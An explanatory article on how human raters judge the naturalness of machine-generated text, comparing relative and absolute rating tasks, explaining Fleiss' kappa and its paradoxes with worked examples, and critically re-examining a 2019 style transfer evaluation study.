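# Relative and absolute human ratings of how natural generated text is, and how far raters agree

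## What are raters asked to do, and what counts as natural?

In human evaluation of generated text, people read what a computer program has written and judge how good it is. Researchers in natural language generation (NLG), the field that builds such programs, rely on human evaluation because automatic scores are a poor substitute. The most popular automatic scores count the words that a program's output shares with a reference text written by a person, so a good sentence that uses different words gets a lower score. The human judges, known as raters or annotators, may be crowd workers, students, subject experts or the researchers themselves. They judge whatever quality the study is about, which here is naturalness, or roughly whether the text reads as if a person wrote it.

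Researchers can ask raters to judge naturalness in two ways. In an absolute task, the rater scores one text on a scale, such as 1 to 5. In a relative task, the rater sees two texts and says which is more natural. Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) found in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* that raters agreed with one another more on the relative task, so they recommended it. How much we can conclude from this finding depends largely on what the raters saw and what question they answered.

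Researchers commonly use both relative and absolute ratings. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 conference papers from 2024 and 2025 on generating longer texts. They found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales (a short row of numbered or labelled steps) in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%, with some papers using more than one. Human evaluation is losing ground to language models that act as judges. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) found human evaluation in 51% of NLG papers in 2020 and 43% in 2025, when 46% used a model as judge. Researchers still check model judges against human ratings, but only 254 of the 679 papers with a model judge reported such a comparison.

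### One source text, two tasks

Mir and colleagues studied style transfer, which means rewriting a text to change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Their texts were Yelp reviews and the attribute was sentiment, so a system had to turn a complaint into praise or the reverse. One human-written source text, in the dataset's lower case and with its split contraction, runs: "would n't recommend until management works on friendliness and communication with residents". A system called ARAE turned it into "highly recommend this place while living in tempe and management". (Tempe is a city in Arizona.)

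In the absolute task, raters score ARAE's output from 1 (not natural at all) to 5 (entirely natural). The output starts well but breaks down in the last two words, so it could be a 2 or a 3. With only the output to go on, the rater has to decide what a 3 means and how much one broken phrase should lower the score. In the relative task, raters see the source text next to the output, without being told which is which, and choose the more natural one. Most people would quickly pick the source.

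Some pairs are harder to judge. Another source text in the same dataset reads "the girls up front incompetent", and ARAE's version, "the girls up front are amazing", adds the verb that the human writer left out. A rater could reasonably prefer the machine's sentence, and Mir and colleagues count that choice as a partial success for the system because the output fooled the rater.

Two other systems also rewrote the first complaint. CAAE produced "would highly recommend management on duty and staff on business". DAR, which deletes the sentiment words and inserts new ones, produced "until management works on friendliness and is a great place for communication with residents".

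### Natural, grammatical, fluent, good

Mir and colleagues define naturalness as the degree to which an output appears as if a human could have written it. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017), in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, asked their raters a narrower question: "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Many people write sentences like "I am living here since three years", so it passes the first test but fails the second.

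Under the first definition, a text is natural if a human could have written it. Every source text is therefore natural, as Mir and colleagues say, and it is hard to see how an output could be *more* natural. The relative task makes sense only because raters judge how a text appears, whoever wrote it. Asking which of two texts a machine wrote is a different task, a version of the Turing test, and Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) list it as a separate method in *Text Generation*, their review of the field. The two questions can get different answers. A rater who knows that machine prose now has few errors may attribute the text with a typo to the human and still think the other one reads more naturally.

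A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of the language. Mir and colleagues reject grammaticality as a stand-in for naturalness because a sentence can be grammatical but meaningless, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously." Natural text can also be ungrammatical, since people write ungrammatical reviews every day. Fluency is harder to define. *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), a survey of people who build these systems, described a fluent text as one that "flows well" and is more than a string of unconnected parts, and listed the native-speaker test as a separate item called naturalness. *Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) ties fluency to how easily a reader understands the text. Mir and colleagues treat both fluency and grammaticality as parts of naturalness.

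Actual instructions to raters respect none of these borders:

- *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) uses the native-speaker question, adjusted for the target style, and calls the result fluency.
- The guidelines in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) also say fluency, and cover ease of reading, resemblance to human language and the absence of phrasing that suggests a machine or a non-native speaker.
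- *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) instructs raters to count English as natural so long as it is grammatical, and to forgive stray spaces of the kind in "don 't". Chomsky's sentence would do very well.

Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Human Evaluation for Style Transfer*, examined 97 papers and found "fluency", "grammaticality", "naturalness", "gibberish language" and "language quality" used as names for the same dimension. They point out that a rater could call a text natural but not grammatical. Across NLG, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, counted over 200 terms for aspects of quality in 165 papers. Studies may also use the same term for different things. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, warn that two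 experiments reporting "fluency" may have evaluated different things. Comparing "naturalness" results from two studies therefore requires checking the question each one used.

Overall quality is broader still, though raters do not always treat it that way. Novikova and colleagues had raters score each text for naturalness and for overall quality, which they described in terms of grammatical correctness and fluency. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the texts in the same order. People may be unable to tell the two qualities apart, but the layout of the task may also have contributed. *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) cites later work by Novikova's group, which found that scores for different criteria are more closely correlated when raters answer the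 questions side by side than when each question comes separately.

The E2E NLG Challenge, a contest between programs that turned structured facts about a restaurant into a sentence or two, had raters judge quality and naturalness in separate tasks. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that raters saw the input facts when they judged quality, which was defined to include adequacy. For naturalness, they answered the native-speaker question without seeing the facts. According to *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge* (2018), a system called Sheff2 won on naturalness and one called Slug won on quality. Sheff2's outputs averaged about 17 words and punctuation marks, and Slug's about 24. Sheff2 may have won on naturalness because a short sentence has fewer chances to sound odd, and raters who can't see the facts can't notice that the price range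 is missing. This is a guess, and because the question and the display changed together, we can't tell which of them produced the different winners.

### Formats for the answer

The 1-to-5 score and the two-way choice are the most common versions of each task, but there are others. The table shows six formats applied to the Yelp complaint and its three rewrites. The answers are invented.

| Format | What the rater does | A possible answer |
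|---|---|---|
| Numbered scale | Gives one text a number from a short list | ARAE's output: 2 out of 5 |
| Slider | Places one text on a continuous line | ARAE's output: 31 out of 100 |
| Forced choice | Picks the more natural of two texts | The source text over ARAE's output |
| Choice with ties | Picks one of two texts or calls them equal | ARAE's and CAAE's outputs: equal |
| Strength of preference | Picks one of two texts and says by how much | The source text, far more natural |
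| Ranking | Puts several texts in order | Source text, DAR, CAAE, ARAE |

Style transfer papers most often use a five-point scale. Briakou and colleagues found that 45 papers had raters judge fluency one text at a time, 26 of them on a scale of 1 to 5, while only 6 had raters compare texts. van der Lee and colleagues prefer seven points with clear verbal labels, based on older research into rating scales. The shortest scale is a yes-or-no question. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) notes that a slider might let raters express finer differences. However, two raters may not mean the same thing by the same slider score.

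When two texts are equally good, forced choice still makes the rater pick one. Novikova and colleagues allowed ties for this reason. However, raters can also choose a tie to avoid thinking hard about the comparison.

Raters can show how strongly they prefer one text by calling it "slightly" or "much" more natural. Magnitude estimation is a more ambitious version. The researcher gives a reference sentence a fixed score, say 100, and a rater gives the next sentence 200 if it seems twice as good or 50 if it seems half as good. The E2E challenge combined this with ranking: each rater saw five systems' outputs for the same restaurant and both scored and ordered them, with ties allowed. Each ordering of five texts gives ten pairwise results, so the 4,239 rankings collected for naturalness gave 42,390. The contest needed this many because its 21 systems formed 210 possible pairs. To reduce the number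 of direct comparisons, the organisers used TrueSkill, an algorithm that updates its estimate of each system's ability after every comparison, with larger changes when the result is unexpected.

Some studies show raters two texts together but ask for a score instead of a choice between them. Novikova and colleagues showed two systems' outputs side by side and had raters score each one from 1 to 6. This is an absolute task by the definition above, but raters could still compare the outputs. To evaluate style rather than naturalness, Mir and colleagues showed raters the source text and the output together and had them score the difference in style from 1 to 5. They call this relative scoring, although the answer is a number on a scale. If raters agree more in such a study than in a plain absolute task, the reason may be the second text on the screen or the form of the answer.

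### Compared with a human, or with another machine

In a relative task, the researcher also has to choose the comparison text, which determines what the result can mean. Mir and colleagues compared each output with its human source text, which tests how close a system comes to human writing. The system has matched its human sources in naturalness if raters prefer its output about half the time, and is far from matching them if raters almost never prefer it.

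Comparing two systems' outputs shows which system is better, but not how good either one is. A forced choice between ARAE's "living in tempe and management" and CAAE's "staff on business" will produce a winner, even though no native speaker would have written either. An even split of wins could come from two excellent systems or two terrible ones.

Raters can compare an output with a human text other than its source. In style transfer, the source says the opposite of the output by design, so a rater comparing the two for naturalness is also comparing, say, a complaint with a compliment. A reference text, which a person writes to do the same job as the output, avoids most of this problem. Van der Lee and colleagues describe how the Conference on Machine Translation has raters compare each output with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. The formality transfer study included one human reference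 among the machine outputs and had raters score them all, which gives an absolute task a human benchmark without asking raters to choose between texts. The problem also mostly disappears when two systems work from the same input, as in the studies by Novikova and colleagues and the E2E organisers, because both outputs are meant to say the same thing.

### Why measure agreement at all

Naturalness ratings can't be checked against a correct answer. If one rater gives ARAE's Tempe sentence a 2 and another gives it a 5, the average of 3.5 is an opinion neither of them holds, and another pair of raters might produce quite a different average. When people working independently give the same answers, that is some evidence that the answers depend on the text and not on who read it. Becker and colleagues add that agreement among humans is a sensible yardstick for a model doing the same task. Researchers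 usually summarize agreement as one number, often Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for matches that would happen by chance, but many don't report one. van der Lee and colleagues found agreement figures in 12.5% of the 2018 papers with a human evaluation, and Mei and colleagues found them in 46% of their more recent sample. A low figure is also ambiguous because, as Mei and colleagues caution, it can come from real differences in taste or from unclear instructions. Unclear instructions are an obvious possible cause when raters judge naturalness. Two raters may see the same faults in the Tempe sentence and still score it differently because one took "natural" to mean grammatical and the other tried to imagine a native speaker saying it.

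## How is Fleiss' kappa calculated, and what moves it?

Fleiss' kappa (κ), which Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971 for studies with more than two raters, measures how much more often raters agree than they would by guessing. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) explains why raw percentages of agreement can't be compared across studies. Raters agree by chance more often when there are fewer labels. Two people guessing at random match half the time with two labels and a third of the time with three. Chance agreement also rises when one label is very common. If 95% of all labels are the same, two raters who assign labels at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of items, so 90% agreement would be worse than guessing.

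The formula corrects for this:

κ = (P̄ − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

P̄ is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is how far the raters' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. κ is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

With three or more raters, some may agree on an item while others don't, so Fleiss counted pairs of raters. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) sets out the calculation for ratings of generated text. Suppose n raters judge a text and nⱼ of them choose label j. The share of pairs that agree on this text is the sum of nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) over all the labels, divided by n(n − 1). P̄ is the average of these shares over all the texts. Pe is the sum of pⱼ² over all the labels, where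 pⱼ is label j's share of all the judgements in the study. Each pⱼ is squared because two independent random draws both land on label j with probability pⱼ × pⱼ.

Here is a small case with made-up votes. Three raters say whether each of five Yelp sentences is natural.

| Text | "Natural" | "Not natural" | Pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human complaint about management | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
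| ARAE's "living in tempe and management" | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| CAAE's "staff on business" | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |
| DAR's "great place for communication" | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| ARAE's "the girls up front are amazing" | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |

Eleven of the 15 pairs agree, so P̄ = 0.733. "Natural" received 9 of the 15 votes, or 0.6, so Pe = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Then κ = (0.733 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44, so the raters reached 44% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Five texts are far too few for a stable figure. If the one rater who judged DAR unnatural had voted with the other two, κ would be 0.70.

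Papers often report just "kappa", which may mean Cohen's kappa, an older coefficient for exactly two raters. Cohen calculated chance agreement separately for each rater, from how often that rater used each label, whereas Fleiss pooled everyone's labels. Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' coefficient therefore generalises a different statistic, Scott's pi, and the name has caused much confusion. The values usually differ only slightly. In their example of two people labelling 100 utterances, Scott's pi is 0.341 and Cohen's kappa is 0.348. Pooling also suits crowdsourced studies, because different people can rate different texts as long as every text gets the same number of ratings.

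### Three raters and two labels

With three raters and two labels, the arithmetic becomes very simple. The raters either all agree or split two to one. If they all agree, all three pairs match. If they split, one pair of the three matches. Let u be the share of items on which the raters are unanimous. Then

P̄ = u × 1 + (1 − u) × 1/3 = (1 + 2u) / 3

If the raters use the two labels equally often, Pe is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Putting both into the formula gives

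κ = (4u − 1) / 3

Three raters choosing between two labels by tossing a fair coin would be unanimous on a quarter of items, and setting u to 0.25 gives a κ of 0. A κ of 0.60 requires unanimity on 70% of items, and a κ of 0.80 requires it on 85%. Observed agreement can't fall below one third in this design, because at least two of the three raters must choose the same label when there are only two.

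### When almost every text gets the same label

The shortcut for κ works only when the labels are balanced. Suppose three raters are unanimous on 85 of 100 texts, so observed agreement is 0.90. The table shows how κ changes as one label becomes more common.

| Split between the two labels | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 70/30 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 80/20 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
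| 90/10 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 95/5 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

Moderate imbalance lowers κ only slightly, but beyond 80/20 κ drops quickly. The 90/10 row helps explain why. Its votes could come from all three raters calling 80 texts natural and 5 unnatural, while only one rater objects to each of the other 15. The raters are then unanimous about 85 of the 100 texts, but about only 5 of the 20 that anybody objected to. In the 95/5 row, 15 texts draw an objection, each from only one rater, so the raters are unanimous about none of them.

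Artstein and Poesio show that when one label is rare, κ is close to the proportion of items given that label by one rater that also get it from another. In the 90/10 example, half of the "unnatural" votes fall on texts where the other raters also voted "unnatural", so the proportion is 0.5, slightly above the κ of 0.44.

Researchers call high agreement with a low κ the kappa paradox, and usually cite Feinstein and Cicchetti's *High agreement but low Kappa* (1990). Gwet, in *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, counts it among kappa's deficiencies, since the coefficient is unduly low for raters who agree almost perfectly. Artstein and Poesio think the low value is justified, because reliable raters can tell the categories apart, and when nearly everything belongs to one category, people can agree very often without being able to do so. Both positions seem partly right, since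 we can't tell from κ alone whether a value near zero on a set of mostly good texts comes from careful raters who had little to disagree about or from raters who clicked "natural" for every text.

A clear recent example comes from Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, a test of whether AI assistants know when to apply a user's stored preferences. Two annotators checked the test material, and the researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for each question:

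- On whether two situations made a properly controlled pair, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, and κ was 0.
- On whether a request was natural and answerable, the annotators rejected three and six of 400 cases, with no overlap. They agreed on 97.75%, just under the 97.77% expected by chance, and κ was −0.010.
- On whether the preference applied in a given situation, they agreed on 99.25% of cases, and κ was 0.985.

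Agreement on whether the preference applied was slightly lower than agreement on the controlled pairs, yet its κ was nearly perfect. The researchers had designed the material so that the preference applied in about half of the situations, which made both labels common. On another question, both annotators gave one and the same answer all 400 times. Chance agreement was therefore 1, which left κ undefined because its formula became zero divided by zero.

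In *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025), three annotators judged 30 stories that a language model had assembled from fragments of human writing. κ was 0.040 for whether a story was relevant to its prompt, although more than nine in ten votes were "yes". The paper reports a majority agreement of 0.922, which is the share of votes that matched the majority. The share of annotator pairs that agreed is about 0.84. The figures imply that the annotators were unanimous on 23 stories and never unanimously voted "no".

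Pham and colleagues attribute their low kappas to skewed labels, which explains the result for relevance but not for whether a person or an AI wrote the story. Votes on that question split 61/39, which is not very lopsided, and κ was −0.075. The annotators were unanimous on only 7 of the 30 stories, fewer than the eight or nine expected from random votes in the same proportions, so the low kappa reflects real disagreement.

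Some coefficients avoid the paradox by defining chance differently. Bennett's S assumes that guessers use every label equally often, so the example with 0.90 agreement scores 0.80 however the labels are balanced. Artstein and Poesio note that a researcher can raise S by adding labels that nobody uses. A third, unused label would raise that 0.80 to 0.85. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, describes Gwet's AC1 as more stable when labels are unbalanced. AC1's chance term shrinks as one label becomes more common, so the 90/10 case scores 0.88. A report can also print the raw percentage next to the coefficient. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this for language models that label answers as safe or unsafe, because on some questions nearly every label was "no".

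### Left and right, or human and machine

In a relative task, the researcher must choose the labels, and this choice alone can change κ a great deal. Suppose three raters each compare 100 machine outputs with their human source texts. All three prefer the human text in 60 pairs and the machine text in 10, and they split two to one for the human text in the remaining 30. Observed agreement is 0.80, and 80% of the votes go to the human text.

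If the labels are "human" and "machine", chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and κ is 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375. The researcher could instead record whether the rater chose the text on the left or the one on the right. With the human text on a random side in each pair, both labels get about half of the votes. Chance agreement is 0.50, and κ is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The raters, texts and votes are the same in both calculations. (All raters must see a given pair in the same arrangement. Otherwise two people who choose the same text may end up with different labels.)

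Coding by side models guessing more realistically, because a rater who doesn't read the texts can pick left or right at random but can't pick the human text 80% of the time. Coding by origin is more useful for finding out whether raters agree on *which* outputs beat their human sources. If everyone prefers the human text every time, κ is 1 by side and undefined by origin.

Label balance affects any comparison of κ between relative and absolute tasks. In a relative task, random placement guarantees balanced labels when the researcher codes choices by side. In an absolute task, the balance depends on how good the texts are and how strict the raters are. If 90% of the votes are "natural", raters with 0.90 agreement get a κ of 0.44, while raters with the same agreement on balanced left-or-right choices get 0.80. The relative task could therefore have a higher κ even if its raters don't agree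 more often.

### Scores are more than labels

Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the scores and the distance between them. It counts two raters as agreeing only if they give a text the same score, so on a five-point scale, 4 against 5 counts as complete disagreement, just as 1 against 5 does. This suits unordered categories but wastes information on a naturalness scale, unless the researcher merges neighbouring points first.

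Rater severity shows how odd the result can be. Suppose one rater scores four texts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a more generous rater scores the same texts 2, 3, 4 and 5. They put the texts in exactly the same order and are always one point apart, but they never give the same score, so κ is −0.28. Other coefficients treat this pair of raters very differently:

| Coefficient | What it measures | Value here |
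|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | Exact matches beyond chance | −0.28 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | Agreement beyond chance, with penalties in proportion to distance | 0.33 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | The same, with penalties in proportion to squared distance | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared distances | One minus observed disagreement divided by expected disagreement | 0.71 |
| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | Share of the variation in scores that comes from the texts, counting severity as error | 0.77 |
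| Intraclass correlation, consistency | The same, ignoring differences in severity | 1.00 |
| Kendall's W | How far raters put the texts in the same order | 1.00 |

Weighted kappa is for two raters. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters and allows missing scores, but the researcher has to choose how to measure the distance between labels. If every disagreement counts equally, alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa in a large study. The intraclass correlation (ICC) also has versions for a single rater's score and for the average of several raters. Averaging cancels out some individual error, so the absolute-agreement figure of 0.77 rises to 0.87 for the average of the two raters.

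A κ of 0 means agreement at chance level. Kendall's W also has a value of 0 at the bottom of its range, which runs to 1, but two raters who rank texts at random will get about 0.5 on average, so a W of 0.5 from two raters is no evidence of agreement. James warns more generally that scores from different coefficients aren't always comparable. If a study reports alpha for its five-point scores and kappa for its two-way choices, the difference between them may come from the coefficients as much as from the tasks.

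### "Fair", "moderate" and other labels

Researchers often describe κ in words, using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, then "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries, and other fields use different ones. Artstein and Poesio report that most computational linguists adopted a stricter rule from content analysis, in which a value above 0.8 is good and one between 0.67 and 0.8 allows only tentative conclusions. Klaus Krippendorff, who proposed that rule, later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Celikyilmaz and colleagues found that agreement in evaluations of generated text is usually below what most scales count as acceptable.

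Labels such as "fair" and "moderate" also don't show how factors other than the raters affect κ. In the example with 100 pairs, agreement is "fair" if the researcher records the choices as "human" and "machine", but "moderate" if they are recorded as "left" and "right".

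## What did the 2019 style transfer experiment find?

Mir and colleagues wanted researchers to evaluate style transfer in one standard way. The papers that introduced CAAE, ARAE and DAR all included human ratings, but each used its own instructions and scale, so readers couldn't compare the scores. Mir and colleagues evaluated three aspects separately: style transfer intensity (how far the sentiment moved), content preservation (how much of the other meaning was kept) and naturalness. For each aspect, they compared a new rating task with the older one and preferred whichever produced higher agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss' kappa.

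Raters agreed more about naturalness in the relative task than in the absolute task. The average κ was 0.526 for the relative task, compared with 0.312 or 0.170 for the absolute task, depending on how Mir and colleagues turned the scores into labels. Most of the gain in agreement came from two of the three systems.

### Three systems, twelve settings

CAAE and ARAE are neural networks that compress a sentence into a set of numbers and generate a new sentence from those numbers. They don't have to reuse the original words, which is why a complaint about management was rewritten to mention Tempe. DAR deletes the sentiment words, searches for related words with the opposite sentiment, and uses a neural network to combine them with the remaining words. Its outputs can therefore keep long stretches of the human-written sentence.

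Each system has a setting that affects how much it changes a text. Mir and colleagues used five values for CAAE, three for ARAE and four for DAR, so the raters saw both slight and drastic rewrites. Half of the source texts were positive and half negative. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged each text.

The paper gives the sample as 244 texts per aspect and per system, but the real number was probably 244 per *setting*. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) reused the style and content ratings in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics* and counted 2,928 rated outputs, which is 12 times 244. The naturalness results also fit the larger number. One CAAE percentage, 56.07, is 684 out of 1,220, and no whole number out of 244 produces it. By the same reasoning, the naturalness results cover 732 outputs from ARAE and 976 from DAR.

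### From five scores to two labels

Raters chose from five possible answers in the absolute task, which earlier studies had used, and from two in the relative task. A κ for five labels isn't comparable with a κ for two, so Mir and colleagues applied a threshold, τ, to the absolute scores. They labeled a text "natural" if its score was at or above τ and "unnatural" if it was lower. For example, scores of 3 to 5 counted as natural at τ = 3, and scores of 2 to 5 did at τ = 2.

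Mir and colleagues define "natural" here as more natural than the source, to match the choice in the relative task. However, raters in the absolute task didn't compare anything with the source. A rater who gave the Tempe sentence a 2 out of 5 probably thought it was bad, but at τ = 2 that rater counts as having preferred it to the human complaint.

These are all the kappas they report for naturalness:

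| System | Relative task | Absolute task, τ = 2 | Absolute task, τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAE | 0.741 | 0.415 | 0.215 |
| CAAE | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.193 |
| DAR | 0.259 | 0.201 | 0.103 |
| Average | 0.526 | 0.312 | 0.170 |

The relative task has the highest κ in every row. Its average κ exceeds that of the absolute task by 0.356 when the threshold is 3, but by only 0.214 when the threshold is 2. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on a threshold that the researchers chose after collecting the ratings.

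### An uneven gain

Compared with κ at τ = 2, κ on the relative task was higher by 0.326 for ARAE, 0.258 for CAAE and 0.058 for DAR. Mir and colleagues give no confidence intervals for their kappas. A rough calculation with the larger sample sizes, assuming balanced labels and independent texts, gives each gain a 95% margin of error of 0.05 to 0.06. The gains for ARAE and CAAE are far larger than that margin, but the gain for DAR is about the same size and could be due to chance. Unbalanced labels would make the margins wider.

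If we again assume balanced labels, the relative kappas imply that all three raters chose the same text in about 81% of ARAE's pairs, 68% of CAAE's and 44% of DAR's. Raters choosing at random would all agree on 25% of pairs.

DAR may have gained so little because its method keeps much of the source text. "Until management works on friendliness and is a great place for communication with residents" shares most of its words with the complaint it came from, so the rater is comparing two similar sentences, one of which goes slightly wrong in the middle. ARAE's sentence about Tempe is much easier to reject. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because raters also agreed least about DAR in the absolute task, where they had no source text to confuse with the output. DAR's outputs may just have been harder to judge.

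Agreement between raters depended about as much on the system as on the task. At τ = 2, agreement was 0.415 when raters gave absolute scores to ARAE's outputs, but only 0.259 when they compared DAR's outputs with the source texts. The results for DAR alone give little reason to recommend the relative task.

It is also unclear how Mir and colleagues coded the choices, though their description of the two groups suggests the labels "source" and "output" rather than "left" and "right". The same votes can produce quite different kappas under the two codings, as the earlier example with 100 pairs showed. Knowing how often raters preferred the output would help to settle how much this matters, but the paper doesn't report it.

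### Style and content

Mir and colleagues report that relative ratings of style transfer intensity did not improve agreement between raters, measured by κ, but they don't give the figures. Raters in the older task scored how strongly the output showed the target sentiment, while raters in the new task scored the difference in style between the source and the output. Mir and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the complexity of the task or to uncertainty among the raters.

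The paper's explanation is plausible. To score the difference, a rater has to judge the sentiment of two texts and then turn the gap into a number, whereas the naturalness task only requires a choice. If the explanation is right, showing a second text isn't enough to raise agreement, and the two-way choice may have helped instead. But the new style task also changed the question from how positive or negative the output is to how different the texts are, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the second text.

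In both versions of the content preservation task, raters compared the source with the output and scored their similarity from 1 to 5. In the earlier version, they had to ignore sentiment words, since a complaint and a compliment differ in meaning, but they didn't necessarily agree on which words those were. For the new version, Mir and colleagues automatically built a list of sentiment words and replaced those words in the texts with a placeholder. "The girls up front incompetent" and "the girls up front are amazing" then differed only by the word "are".

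Masking raised the average κ from 0.173 to 0.297, and the gain was nearly the same for every system: 0.131 for CAAE and 0.120 for each of the others. Agreement on naturalness improved more on average, but far less evenly. The content result shows that researchers can also raise agreement by removing something that raters interpret differently, while leaving the form of the answer alone. (For the formula for κ, Mir and colleagues cite a 1973 paper by Fleiss and Jacob Cohen about weighted kappa, so the content figures may or may not give credit for near misses. With only two labels, as for naturalness, weighting makes no difference.)

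### Agreement with a classifier

Three raters could agree because they share a mistake, so it helps to compare their judgements with something else. For each system, Mir and colleagues trained classifiers to tell human source texts from machine outputs. One kind used only individual words, and the other was a neural network. They then counted how often a classifier and the human raters picked the same text as more natural. The table gives the percentages.

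| Classifier and rating task | ARAE | CAAE | DAR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier, relative task | 66.67 | 64.51 | 65.57 | 65.58 |
| Word classifier, absolute task | 49.45 | 56.07 | 65.16 | 56.89 |
| Neural classifier, relative task | 67.90 | 67.87 | 62.30 | 66.02 |
| Neural classifier, absolute task | 50.68 | 57.38 | 61.07 | 56.38 |

Both classifiers matched the relative judgements about 66% of the time and the absolute ones 56% or 57% of the time. Again, ARAE and CAAE account for nearly all of the difference. For DAR, agreement was higher on the relative task by only about one percentage point or less.

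These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they may not be independent support for the relative task. If raters and a classifier each independently prefer the source text in 80% of pairs, they will agree on 68% of pairs, which is as high as any figure in the table. If the absolute scores, after thresholding, label half of the outputs natural, the same classifier will agree with those labels 50% of the time by chance. Agreement can therefore differ between the tasks even if neither set of human judgements is related to the classifier's.

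Mir and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, replying that raters and classifiers did not favour the source almost every time. They cite a plot in which the output is often preferred, but the plot shows a classifier's preferences, not the raters'. They also don't report which threshold they used for the absolute scores in this comparison. The second line of evidence is therefore weaker than the ten-point difference suggests.

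### Missing details and missing ratings

Mir and colleagues conclude that the relative task does better "across multiple thresholds", but they tried only two of the four that would divide a five-point scale. They left out τ = 5 and τ = 4, although many people would reserve "natural" for a 4 or a 5, as τ = 4 does. They also didn't publish the distribution of scores, which would at least have shown how lopsided the labels would become at each threshold.

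The paper also doesn't report whether the same workers did both tasks. If different people did them, one group may have been more careful than the other. If the same people did both, practice on one task or memory of a sentence could have affected their ratings in the other. Either arrangement is reasonable, but readers need to know which one was used to interpret the difference in results.

Gaps like these were normal. In *A Call for Standardization and Validation of Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, Ostheimer, Nagda and colleagues (2023) checked 89 style transfer papers, 68 of which had a human evaluation. Only one of the 68 described its evaluation adequately, according to a checklist that included the raters' background, number and pay. Only five released their ratings, including Mir and colleagues, who failed the checklist and reported no significance test or power analysis for the human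 evaluation.

The 2019 paper's public repository, *style transfer model evaluation*, lists a folder of human and automated evaluations, but the released ratings don't appear to be enough to recalculate how far raters agreed on naturalness. Pauli and colleagues list style and content ratings for this dataset but none for naturalness. They also report that the released human scores are only averages over the raters. Averages would be enough for the relative task, since with three raters a two-thirds share can only mean two votes to one. But nobody could use them to recalculate κ for the absolute task, because an average of 3 could come from three 3s or from a 1, a 3 and a 5.

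### Judging naturalness since 2019

CAAE dates from 2017 and the other two systems from 2018, and all three are now outdated. Large language models rewrite text in almost any style without producing phrases like "staff on business". The high κ for ARAE therefore comes from comparisons in which one text is often visibly broken, and these are now rare. The small gain for DAR may be a better guide to comparisons between two readable texts, although three raters and one old system are weak evidence for that.

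Other researchers mostly kept using absolute scores. Briakou and colleagues reviewed papers through early 2021 and found six with relative fluency ratings, all from 2018 and 2019. Their relative category covers comparisons between systems' outputs, so a comparison with the source doesn't clearly fit it. Ostheimer and colleagues explicitly count ratings against the source as absolute, including those from the 2019 naturalness task.

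A more recent example of absolute scoring is a 2022 study by Reif and colleagues, who used language models for style transfer. Six professional annotators scored fluency from 1 to 100 after a practice session in which they could ask questions, according to *ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025). Onderková and colleagues repeated only the ratings of meaning, using crowd workers and no practice session. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.103, and a method that merely paraphrased the source fell from first place to last. These results suggest that absolute scores can be fragile, but the study had no relative task for comparison.

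The 2019 advice about automatic measures also had mixed success. Mir and colleagues found no significant correlation between human scores and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds a text. Of the 45 papers in the review by Ostheimer and colleagues that measured fluency automatically, 40 still used perplexity. Some researchers followed the advice. *Towards Robust and Semantically Organised Latent Representations for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022), for example, cites the finding and scores naturalness with classifiers instead. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) also found only limited correlations between human fluency scores and perplexity from the language model GPT-2. The much larger GPT-4, used as a judge, did relatively well on sentiment transfer.

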